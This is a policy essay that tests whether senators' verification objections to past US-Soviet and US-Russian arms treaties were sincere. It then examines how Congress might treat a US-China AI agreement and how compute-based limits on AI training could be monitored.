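The best-known accusation of insincerity is against Republicans who approved the Moscow Treaty in 2003, though it had no verification of its own, and then opposed New START in 2010, saying its verification was too weak. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made this charge in August 2010, quoting five Republican senators from 2003. Jim Bunning of Kentucky, for example, had called the Moscow Treaty's level of verification "what is needed". But Wayne Allard, Bill Frist and John Warner had left the Senate before New START reached it, so the quotations support the charge only against the other two, Bunning and Jon Kyl.

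Of the 26 senators who voted against New START, all Republicans, between 11 and 16 had voted for the Moscow Treaty on March 6, 2003. Sixteen of the 26 were in the Senate that day, and the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003) shows that nobody voted against the treaty and five senators did not vote. Bunning missed the 2010 vote on New START, but according to the Congressional Record he would have voted no. Not all of these senators based their opposition to New START on verification. Saxby Chambliss, Mike Enzi, Charles Grassley, James Inhofe and Mitch McConnell all complained about it, so the charge of insincerity applies most directly to them.

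Bond answered the charge in his November 2010 speech. He said the United States had already decided to make the Moscow Treaty's cuts whether or not Russia did. This is a strong argument, because Colin Powell had told senators the same thing before they voted. Bond also said START I's inspections were still in force when the Senate approved the treaty, but this argument is weaker because START I was due to expire three years before the treaty's limit applied. Richard Lugar recalled in the Congressional Record that he and others had raised this problem at the time. He said the treaty's advocates had expected that by then there would be another START system or no need for verification.

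Relations with Russia had also worsened. In 2003 Kyl praised the Moscow Treaty for assuming "a degree of trust" between countries no longer close to war. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, so he could reasonably ask for stricter verification in 2010.

Paula DeSutter, the State Department's head of verification under Bush, is harder to defend. In 2007 she said that many of START I's provisions, including its detailed lists of weapons, were no longer necessary. In 2010 she criticized New START's verification and blamed Obama for letting START I lapse. The war in Georgia might explain why she grew more worried about Russia, but she was still blaming Obama for losing measures she had called unnecessary.

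Democrats had done something similar in reverse. In 2002 John Kerry called the Moscow Treaty's verification a "gaping hole". The next year he proposed an amendment to strengthen verification, which lost 50 to 45, according to Kreps and colleagues. None of the 45 then voted against the treaty.

### Would a better treaty have changed votes?

John Glenn's objections to SALT II pass the tests most clearly. He belonged to the president's party and wanted to support the treaty. His doubts followed the loss of the listening posts in Iran, and he proposed specific remedies. He said he might still vote yes if the United States rebuilt its monitoring in time, which it could do without relying on Moscow.

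David Boren and William Cohen acted much the same way over the INF Treaty. They recommended a delay until the Soviets clarified the inspection rights. After the Soviets did so, five senators voted against the treaty, and neither Boren nor Cohen was among them.

Bond also set a standard by asking for a treaty that American intelligence could verify "without relying on Russia's good graces", as START I's counting rule had allowed. He had voted for START I, so the standard could be met. But he said that no amount of tinkering could fix New START, and his complaints also covered American reductions and missile defence, so restoring the counting rule might not have won his vote.

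Other senators set a standard that no treaty could meet. Enzi demanded "full verification", and five Republicans on the Foreign Relations Committee wanted "absolute confidence" in American monitoring. A senator could sincerely hold that standard, but would then have to oppose every arms treaty. Enzi was in the Senate in 2003, when nobody voted against a treaty that had no verification provisions.

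Amendments that would force a renegotiation also raise suspicion. Inhofe's proposal to triple New START's inspections had to change the treaty's text, because only Russia could let more inspectors in. James Risch's amendment on short-range weapons would have changed only the preamble. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 283* shows that all 32 votes for it came from Republicans, while five Republicans joined the Democrats against it. In answer to a similar amendment on missile defence, Kerry pointed out that such preamble language had no legal force. The Senate stated its views on short-range weapons and missile defence in its own resolution, which didn't need Russia's agreement. Risch's amendment therefore looks more like an attempt to kill the treaty than Inhofe's does.

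Just before Kerry spoke, McConnell argued that debating a treaty was pointless if the Senate could never amend it. That is a fair defence of the Senate's right to amend, but it does not explain why senators would use that right on words with no legal effect.

The table shows how many senators fit several voting patterns. Most of the figures are minimums, because they come from comparing totals and allowing for absences.

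| Voting pattern | Senators | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| For the Moscow Treaty in 2003, against New START in 2010 | 11 to 16 | A double standard, or a change in circumstances |
| For the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, against the test ban in 1999 | At least 21 | Something other than monitoring or the president's party |
| For certifying the count of SS-20s in 1988, then for the INF Treaty without it | At least 6 | A concern about monitoring that did not decide the vote |
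| For Kerry's amendment in 2003, then for the Moscow Treaty without it | At least 40 | The same |
| For Inhofe's extra inspections in 2010, then for New START without them | At least 4 | The same |

### Did the objections follow the facts?

At least 21 Republican senators voted for the chemical weapons treaty in 1997 and against the test ban in 1999. Twenty-nine Republicans had voted for the first treaty, but four of them had left the Senate by the second vote, and only four Republicans supported the test ban. The switches are especially informative because President Clinton sought consent for both treaties and the intelligence agencies had serious doubts about monitoring either one. The treaties' terms probably explain much of the change, since the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons but many senators wanted to keep the option of nuclear testing.

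Republicans were also determined to deny Clinton any foreign policy success after they had impeached him and failed to remove him from office in February 1999, according to Jeong's *Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification* (2020).

Some opponents of the test ban were fairly open about their political reasons. Jesse Helms told Clinton in January 1998 that he would hold no hearings on it until the administration submitted two other agreements, one of them the Kyoto Protocol on global warming. The day before the Senate rejected the treaty, Bob Smith of New Hampshire argued against postponing the vote because Clinton could then claim to have saved the treaty. "There is no conservative victory in that," he said. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* includes both statements. Its author, Daryl Kimball, led a coalition that had campaigned for the treaty.

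Kimball also cites Kyl's claim that 34 senators had agreed by September 14 to vote no, exactly enough to block the treaty. The hearings ended on October 7, and the Washington Post reported the CIA's difficulties in monitoring Russia's test site only in early October, so neither can have persuaded those 34. But the treaty had been before the Senate for two years, and Smith said he had attended five years of hearings on the subject, so deciding early does not prove that senators had ignored the evidence.

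Lugar had supported other arms treaties, and his opposition to the test ban did not depend on party. He voted against the test ban under a Democratic president in 1999, then led the Republican case for another Democratic president's treaty in 2010. But he also supported the Moscow Treaty despite its poor verification, so that flaw alone was not enough to make him vote no.

Lugar's statement against the test ban helped opponents whose motives were more political. One of them put an article into the Congressional Record (1999) arguing that with Lugar on their side, Republicans could defeat the treaty "without fear of serious domestic political repercussions".

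The opposition of Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, to SALT II also came before much of the evidence. He came out against the treaty on June 27, 1979, more than three months before the Intelligence Committee published its findings. In a memo that May, two Carter aides had predicted that Baker, who was thinking about the presidency, would support it only for "a huge and well-publicized price". The aides worked for his likely opponent, so their memo is weak evidence of his motives. Barry Goldwater, by contrast, was not using verification as a pretext, since he concluded that the treaty was verifiable and still planned to vote against it.

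### What political scientists have found

Frank Wayman (1985) studied Senate votes on defence from 1967 to 1983 in *Arms Control and Strategic Arms Voting in the U.S. Senate*. He found that senators still in office at the end of the 1970s took the same side on SALT II as they had on limiting missile defences in the late 1960s, when the listening posts in Iran were still working. For most of these senators, losing the posts probably added another argument for a position they already held.

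Party seems to have become more influential since then. James DeLaet and James Scott examined arms control in the Senate from 1960 to 2001 and found party increasingly important, according to Jeong. Woolf, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, observed in *Congress and Arms Control* in 1999 that few members followed arms control agreements closely, and that a growing share of those who did thought the agreements harmed American security.

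Jeong tested whether senators were following their voters by estimating each state's support for the test ban and New START from national polls and census data, then comparing those estimates with how senators voted. The analysis also included a score for each senator's ideology, calculated from all their roll-call votes. Conservative senators were much more likely to vote no on both treaties. Once the analysis accounted for ideology, state opinion made no clear difference.

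A majority in every state supported New START, from about 57 percent in Arkansas and Oklahoma to about 80 percent in Hawaii and Connecticut. Half of Republican respondents supported it in December 2010, but two-thirds of the Republican senators who voted opposed it. However, in a Pew survey that month, 83 percent said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

Jeong's result does not show that the verification objections were insincere, because the analysis did not measure what senators thought about monitoring. Conservative senators may simply have distrusted Russia more. The Foreign Policy Research Institute article also used data on senators' ideology, but it argued that ideology could not fully explain the opposition to New START and gave more weight to polarization and elections.

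Case studies can look more closely at individual senators. In the late Cold War, Michael Krepon and Dan Caldwell commissioned a set of them for *The politics of arms control treaty ratification*, on the premise that ratification politics can matter as much as the negotiations. SALT II was one of their examples of a treaty whose benefits were lost without Senate consent. Case studies can reveal bargains that a regression misses, but they still require inferring motives from what senators said and did.

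Kreps and colleagues combined case studies with a comparison of treaties. They list 15 major arms control agreements with Moscow since 1945. All nine that Republican presidents signed won approval, as did four of the six that Democrats signed. With so few cases, the difference between the parties could easily be chance. If a president's party had no effect, both of the agreements that failed would be Democratic ones about one time in seven.

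Their stronger evidence is that Carter and Obama had to make much larger concessions for the Senate's consent than Nixon or George W. Bush did. They attribute the difference to senators' distrust of dovish presidents.

A senator who distrusted Obama as a negotiator could examine his treaties more closely than Bush's without being dishonest, which complicates the test of applying the same standard to every president. Michael McFaul, who worked for Obama's National Security Council, told Kreps and colleagues that Bush could have asked senators to trust him, but that they "did not trust that Obama had made the best, smartest deal he could". Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, said that a president who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons would not be an effective negotiator.

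### How distrust raises the standard

A senator's demand for verification can also reasonably depend on the rest of the treaty. Nancy Gallagher argues in her history of nuclear verification, as summarized in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), that technical evidence limits the range of reasonable standards but cannot determine which one to adopt. In early 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept, not on a seismologist's calculation. They eventually signed a treaty that left out underground tests.

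The formula from Kreps and colleagues for a politician's satisfaction, (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *r*), shows how this works. Here *m* and *r* are the shares that the country and its rival spend on their militaries, and *g* is the politician's hawkishness. As an invented example, suppose both countries spend 0.25, and a treaty would have the country cut to 0.15 and the rival to 0.20.

A moderate senator with a *g* of 1 gains about 0.029 if the rival complies and loses 0.025 if the rival makes no cuts, and so should vote yes if the chance of compliance is above 47 percent. A hawk with a *g* of 1.2 has less to gain and more to lose, and needs that chance to be at least 78 percent. If the treaty required the country to cut a little further, to 0.14, both would need a higher chance of compliance to vote yes.

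| | Country cuts to 0.15 | Country cuts to 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate senator (*g* = 1) | 47% | 59% |
| Hawkish senator (*g* = 1.2) | 78% | 93.5% |

*Illustrative figures. The lowest chance of compliance at which each senator would vote yes.*

If the intelligence agencies convinced both senators that the rival had a 70 percent chance of complying, the moderate would vote for either version of the treaty and the hawk would vote for neither. The hawk could truthfully say that the verification was not good enough, even though the hawk might have accepted the same verification in a treaty with better terms.

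Partisanship can produce the same vote. Suppose the moderate senator also gains 0.03 from denying the president a victory. Under the milder treaty, the senator would gain only 0.029 from a rival who complied, so the senator votes no even if compliance is certain. A hawk with a *g* of 1.42 and no interest in party politics would vote the same way, so the two motives are indistinguishable in the model.

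Bob Smith opposed the test ban for a mix of reasons. In his speech against it, he said that the United States could not verify what other countries did and that its own weapons would become unreliable without tests, so countries that cheated would gradually catch up. His objection to the treaty's effect on the American arsenal made the monitoring gap more dangerous in his view. He also wanted a conservative victory, and we cannot tell from his vote how much each reason mattered.

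The doubts about monitoring were usually real, since intelligence agencies and treaty supporters shared many of them. But few senators showed, as Glenn did, that better monitoring could win their vote. Most opponents named in the records had other strong objections and would probably have voted against the same treaty even with better monitoring.

### The supporters' record

Supporters also applied their standards unevenly. On December 20, 2010, Kerry told the Senate that the Joint Chiefs believed New START was "entirely verifiable". Two months earlier, his own committee had reported that it would still be difficult to determine with certainty how many deployed warheads Russia had. His statement omitted that difficulty, just as the Carter White House's summary of the Intelligence Committee's findings on SALT II had omitted findings that might worry senators.

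Rosalynn Carter had vouched for SALT II's verification in April 1979, before the negotiators had even settled the treaty's terms.

Kimball, writing soon after the 1999 vote, claimed that existing monitoring systems together could detect nuclear tests of one ton or less. In 2002, the National Academies put the threshold for the completed international network at about 100 tons. Kimball was also counting American intelligence and civilian stations, which can detect smaller tests in some places, but his figure made the gap in detection look much smaller than it was. He did admit that the smallest explosions might escape notice.

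Party loyalty was at least as strong among Democrats. No Democrat voted against the test ban, and ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298* shows that all 56 Democrats who voted on New START supported it, along with both independents. Thirteen Republicans broke with most of their party to support it. If Republican opposition is a sign that some senators followed their party instead of the evidence, so is unanimous Democratic support.

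Gallagher found that both sides used real uncertainty to their advantage in the long dispute over whether nuclear tests could be hidden in underground cavities. Opponents of a test ban assumed that a cheating country would find suitable rock and dig unnoticed, while supporters stressed how hard this would be and what would happen to the country if it were caught.

Other supporters were more candid. William Cohen, on the test ban, and Kenneth Adelman, on the chemical weapons treaty, accepted the opponents' main technical point but argued that the treaties were still worth having.

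## Who in Congress could block an AI agreement?

The Senate would consider an AI agreement with China as a treaty only if the president submitted it as one. Any 34 senators could then block it. If he made it a political understanding, opponents would have to pass a law to stop him, and they would need two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. President Trump has not had to choose yet. So far the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of these agreements provides for verification.

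### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The current talks are a second attempt. Under President Biden, American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after Trump took office, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in China in May 2026.

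At their Washington summit in September, the United States and China gave their AI dialogue a name and added a channel for reporting incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese statement called it an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November the governments still had not said publicly what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even if the channel works perfectly, each government will learn from it only what the other chooses to report.

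Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Washington might learn how Chinese developers are supposed to test their models, but it would still have to take China's word that they test them that way.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, and does not mention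 military decisions. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted at the end of the month.

The September statements promised another session of the dialogue in or by November. By November 17 the governments had not announced a date, and neither Bessent's nor Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions a separate session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

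### Four legal routes

A president who wanted a more ambitious agreement could choose among four legal forms.

| Route | Votes needed in Congress | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | INF Treaty, 1988 |
| Agreement approved by a law or joint resolution | A majority in each house, and usually 60 senators to end debate | SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None | Hotline with Moscow, 1963 |
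| Political commitment, not legally binding | None | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

In 1972 President Nixon used two of these routes at once. He sent the ABM Treaty, which had no end date, to the Senate as a treaty, and asked both houses to approve the Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on missile launchers, by joint resolution. The Senate passed the resolution by 88 votes to 2, but only after adding Henry Jackson's amendment on equal limits, so Nixon still had to bargain with the hawks. Today a joint resolution would need 60 senators to end debate, seven fewer than a treaty needs, but it would also have to pass the House.

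Presidents have used executive agreements for measures that resemble the AI incident channel. Kennedy used one to set up the hotline, and Nixon used one in 1972 to prevent dangerous encounters between American and Soviet warships, but neither agreement limited weapons.

The Iran deal was more ambitious, even though it was only a political commitment. Iran accepted extensive international inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. A president can therefore get another country to accept verification without a treaty.

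Two months before the negotiators finished, Congress intervened anyway by passing a law that required President Obama to submit the Iran deal for review. During the review, he could not lift the sanctions that Congress had imposed. Congress could then pass a resolution of disapproval, but Obama could veto it. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on the resolution, two short of the 60 they needed. The deal survived with the support of 42 senators, 25 fewer than a treaty would have needed.

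That review law applied only to Iran. Congress could pass a similar one for AI, but Trump could veto it. Congress would also have less leverage this time, because it had written many of the Iran sanctions into law, while the limits on selling AI chips to China are mostly executive regulations that Trump could relax without a vote.

Congress would have more power over an agreement that included verification on American soil. If China admitted American inspectors, it would probably expect the United States to admit Chinese ones, and private companies own most of the data centres they would want to see. A president's promise to China would not by itself oblige those companies to let anyone in. The Chemical Weapons Convention raised the same problem, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies accept inspections. Biden used an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to make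 AI developers report their largest training runs, but using it to admit Chinese inspectors would be a much bigger step and would probably be challenged in court. An AI agreement would therefore be easiest to make without Congress if it included no verification in the United States.

Congress can also withhold money. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from spending on bilateral projects with China unless Congress specifically allows them. A similar provision in a spending bill could stop American officials from comparing test methods with their Chinese counterparts.

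### Would AI count as an armament?

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, as amended, forbids actions that would "obligate the United States to reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with a further act of Congress. If this rule covers an AI agreement, the president cannot make the agreement binding on his own authority, but Congress could still approve it by joint resolution.

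The act does not define "armaments". It would almost certainly cover a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human approval. The understanding Bessent described is harder to classify, because it would restrict how commanders use AI without taking any weapon away from them.

A limit on the computing power used to train commercial models would be the most disputed case. A chatbot is not an armament in the ordinary sense, but if the armed forces used the same model to plan operations or break into enemy networks, the limit would also restrict American military power. A senator could then reasonably argue that the act applied. The more an administration stressed the military dangers of advanced AI to justify an agreement, the harder it would be to deny that the agreement limited armaments.

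A political commitment probably avoids the rule because it does not legally "obligate" the United States to do anything. Courts also tend to stay out of such disputes. When Senator Barry Goldwater sued President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan without the Senate's approval, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979.

The Senate can apply political pressure instead. In 2002 the Bush administration at first preferred an informal arrangement for nuclear cuts with Russia. It submitted a treaty after Senators Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms, who agreed on little else in arms control, jointly insisted on one. In several resolutions, including the one on START II, the Senate has gone further than the act and declared that it would consider militarily significant limits only as treaties.

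### The Senate from January 2027

Democrats won control of both houses in the November elections. They need at least 51 seats to control the Senate, because a Republican vice president breaks ties. The table shows how many Republican votes a treaty would need for different sizes of Democratic majority.

| Democratic seats | Republican votes needed for a treaty | Republican votes needed to end debate on a joint resolution |
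|---|---|---|
| 51 | 16 of 49 (33%) | 9 |
| 53 | 14 of 47 (30%) | 7 |
| 55 | 12 of 45 (27%) | 5 |
| 57 | 10 of 43 (23%) | 3 |

*Democratic seats include independents who sit with the party. The figures assume that all 100 senators vote and that every Democrat votes yes.*

New START won 13 Republican votes in 2010, which would be enough to approve an AI treaty if Democrats held at least 54 seats and stayed united. But of those senators, only Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski were still in office in 2026. Several of the treaty's opponents have since risen to senior positions, including John Thune, who leads the Senate Republicans, and his deputy, John Barrasso. Barrasso, Roger Wicker and Jim Risch were three of the five Republicans who demanded "absolute confidence" in the monitoring of New START.

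Trump will be president until January 2029, so any AI treaty that this Senate considers will probably be his. That could help win Republican votes, since every major arms agreement that a Republican president signed with Moscow won approval. It could also lose Democratic votes. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, said in September that Trump had "negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). If Trump offered China better chips in return for limits on AI, Schumer might well oppose the deal. In 2015 he was one of four Senate Democrats who voted against Obama's Iran deal.

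Democrats will also chair the Foreign Relations Committee and control the Senate's schedule, so only a Democratic chairman could hold up a treaty as Helms did with the test ban.

### What senators have asked for

On September 23, the day before Trump was due to meet Xi, Maria Cantwell of Washington State and 16 other Democratic senators wrote to urge Trump to discuss AI at the summit. In the letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's press release *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they asked for talks on testing standards, the monitoring of models and human control of autonomous systems. They also asked for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", but didn't specify a technology or how much certainty it should provide. The committee described the aim as a "formal agreement", which need not mean a treaty.

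Seventeen senators are half the number needed to block a treaty. If all 17 refused to support a treaty without verification, Democrats with 55 seats would supply only 38 votes for it, and it would need 29 of the 45 Republicans instead of 12. The signers did not threaten this in the letter, and some may have left the Senate before a vote. But the letter suggests that a president could lose Republican votes if a treaty included too little verification, and Democratic votes as well if it included none.

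Republican senators have concentrated on keeping AI chips away from China. Tom Cotton of Arkansas has proposed putting location tracking on advanced chips and requiring exporters to report any that buyers divert or tamper with. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Risch joined Schumer and another Democrat, Andy Kim, on a bill to press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Wicker, who chairs Armed Services, agreed to include Cotton's bill in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill. We can infer from these proposals that the senators distrust China, but not whether they would vote for an agreement that restrained it.

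Cotton's record on Iran gives a better idea of how he might respond. He cast the Senate's only vote against the 2015 review law because he wanted the deal submitted as a treaty. He had also organized a letter in which 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

Republicans who worry about AI may still oppose cooperating with China. Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But in January 2025 Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit American companies from doing AI research with Chinese ones. Other Republicans oppose strict rules even at home. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that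 the United States would lose "our edge to China" under a moratorium on AI development, though he was talking about domestic regulation. A treaty that slowed both countries might answer his objection, if he believed China would comply.

### What avoiding the Senate would cost

Trump proved Cotton's warning right in May 2018, when he left the Iran deal less than three years after Obama agreed to it. The Geneva AI channel lasted less than a year. A president who makes an AI agreement without Congress risks having his successor drop it just as easily.

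Treaties offer less protection than this comparison suggests. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019, both without a Senate vote. Reagan observed SALT II's limits until 1986, although the Senate never approved the treaty. Treaties probably last longer mainly because a president usually needs the other party's support to get 67 votes, so his successor is less likely to want to leave.

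Congress can try to make withdrawal harder. In 2023 it prohibited the president from leaving NATO without a new law or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and it could attach a similar rule to an AI agreement. But presidents do not always accept such limits. In 2020 the Trump administration began leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, without giving Congress the 120 days' notice that the law required.

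The risk of abandonment is probably acceptable for a hotline or an exchange of testing methods, since neither country gives up much by taking part. A joint resolution seems the better choice for limits on what AI companies may build. It would satisfy the 1961 act and could also require American companies to accept inspections. That requirement would stay in force until Congress repealed it, unless the resolution made it end with the agreement.

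China would also have to consider how long an American promise might last. If China opened its data centres to foreign monitors in 2027 and a new American president abandoned the agreement in January 2029, China could not take back what the monitors had learned. The more access Washington wants, the more reason Beijing has to ask for a commitment that Congress has approved.

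## Would hawks accept partial verification of an AI agreement?

Some hawks would probably accept partial verification if the agreement only required the two countries to warn each other of the AI models they were building and left American controls on chip exports alone. Far fewer would accept the same monitoring for an agreement that limited what American companies could build.

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes an agreement that could test this. The United States and China could train models of any size, but would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing. A training run builds an AI model by passing data through thousands of chips for weeks or months. Companies would have to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A joint technical secretariat would check these records against lists of chips and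 other evidence, and could ask for access to a site if something did not match.

### What monitors could see

A satellite can find a large data centre without help from China. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) measured sites by how many of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, released in 2022, they could hold. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit into roughly 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or chillers that are unusual on such a small building. In one test, software using satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

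Satellite pictures can also expose false public claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between company announcements and the construction visible at sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis. But a picture of a data centre does not show what its chips are doing, just as a picture of a missile does not show how many warheads it carries.

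Electricity records can help because AI chips use a lot of power around the clock. But smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, and monitors would need Chinese power companies to cooperate.

New AI chips can be counted. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the special memory they need. If these companies cooperated, monitors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Chips already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

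The inventory is weakest in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls its title question unanswered, even though American export policy depends on it. China also makes chips that TSMC's records would not cover. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Huawei would probably produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity this year as the United States. He put the American figure at the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips. Even so, Huawei's output would equal roughly 70,000 to 140,000 B300s, each much more powerful than the older H100.

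Once monitors know where the chips are, they have to learn what the chips are running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods, three of them technical. Security features inside a chip could produce a signed record of its work (attestation). Devices on the cables between chips could compare the traffic with the declared run. Power meters could show whether declared work accounts for all the computing at a site, while a separate, trusted cluster repeats part of the run to check that the results match. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies.

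Baker and colleagues expect that a government could get around the technical methods until engineers improve them substantially. The human methods are closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that can punish informers. Even perfect attestation would reveal nothing about data centres without the devices, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) acknowledge in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Similarly, the American inspectors at Votkinsk could check only what left that factory.

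### What would be hard to catch

Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, though they thought a site with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. How much such a site matters depends on the size of training run the agreement bans, and published proposals set that limit anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If each averages 40 percent of that during training, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would reach 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

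| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

*Assumes that the chips run continuously at 40 percent of their peak speed.*

Harold Brown's argument works fairly well with a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, because a site with 10,000 chips might stay hidden but would need eight years to complete a forbidden run. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the same site could complete one in a month.

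A cheating government could also split a run among several small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) warns that improvements in this technique may make it unsafe to exempt even sites with only hundreds of chips. But using more sites gives American intelligence more chances to discover one. If it had a 10 percent chance of noticing each of ten sites, and the chances were independent, it would have a 65 percent chance of noticing at least one.

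Finding 1,000 chips in an ordinary building would prove little, however, if the agreement let companies own chips without registering them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes monitoring clusters above roughly 16 H100s. An unregistered cluster would then be a violation in itself, as a single SS-20 was under the INF Treaty's total ban, but the two governments would have to register many more sites.

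The threshold would also go out of date. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that training becomes 3 to 60 times more efficient each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^25 in three years. The hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could then train it in three and a half months without breaking the agreement, because the run would be far below the threshold. The Soviet SS-19 likewise surprised the United States without violating SALT I.

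The two governments could keep lowering the threshold, but with each cut they would have to find smaller and better-hidden sites. Senators would have to decide whether officials could lower the threshold without another vote. Developers can also improve some models by running them longer on each problem, which involves no training run to declare.

Finally, a trained model is easy to copy. Barnett puts the leading open models at around a terabyte, and a few chips can run a model that took 10,000 or more to train. A government could probably never prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Daley's agreement does not ban any models, so copying one would not violate it. But if the United States discovered a secret training run only after China had finished and copied the model, it could not stop China from using it.

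The table grades these tasks much as American intelligence agencies graded the limits in SALT II.

| Task | Monitoring confidence | Who supports the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Find a data centre above 10 megawatts that nobody is hiding | High | Koopmanschap and Barten; Federation of American Scientists |
| Track new chips from TSMC | High, if suppliers cooperate | Koopmanschap and Barten; Barnett |
| Find a hidden site with 100,000 H100s | Moderate | Koopmanschap and Barten |
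| Check a declared run at a known site | Moderate, after more research | Baker and colleagues |
| Count the chips already in China | Low | ChinaTalk |
| Find a hidden site with 10,000 H100s or fewer | Low | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Detect a run split among small sites | Low | Scher and Thiergart; Barnett |
| Confirm that no copies of a model remain | Low | Barnett |

*The grades are inferences from published research. Intelligence agencies may have better methods.*

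Koopmanschap and Barten admit that the top grade depends heavily on one satellite study. Barnett works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to preserve the option of restraining AI soon, so he has some reason to stress how hard monitoring will become. But even researchers who favour strict limits on AI give several of these tasks grades as low as a sceptical senator might.

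### The case against any deal

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think China wants AI arms control agreements because it intends to cheat. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They expect American law to make American companies comply and the Communist Party to ensure that Chinese companies do not. They also think China is behind in both models and hardware, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down.

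Dodge and Hochberg's second objection is that AI has no inventory for inspectors to count. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a hacking campaign at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument, which they then edited.

They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise instead of making a deal. They cite estimates that the West's advantage in these inputs could last five to ten years, and believe good policy could make it last ten. Feith's numbers support part of this argument. He told the senators that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

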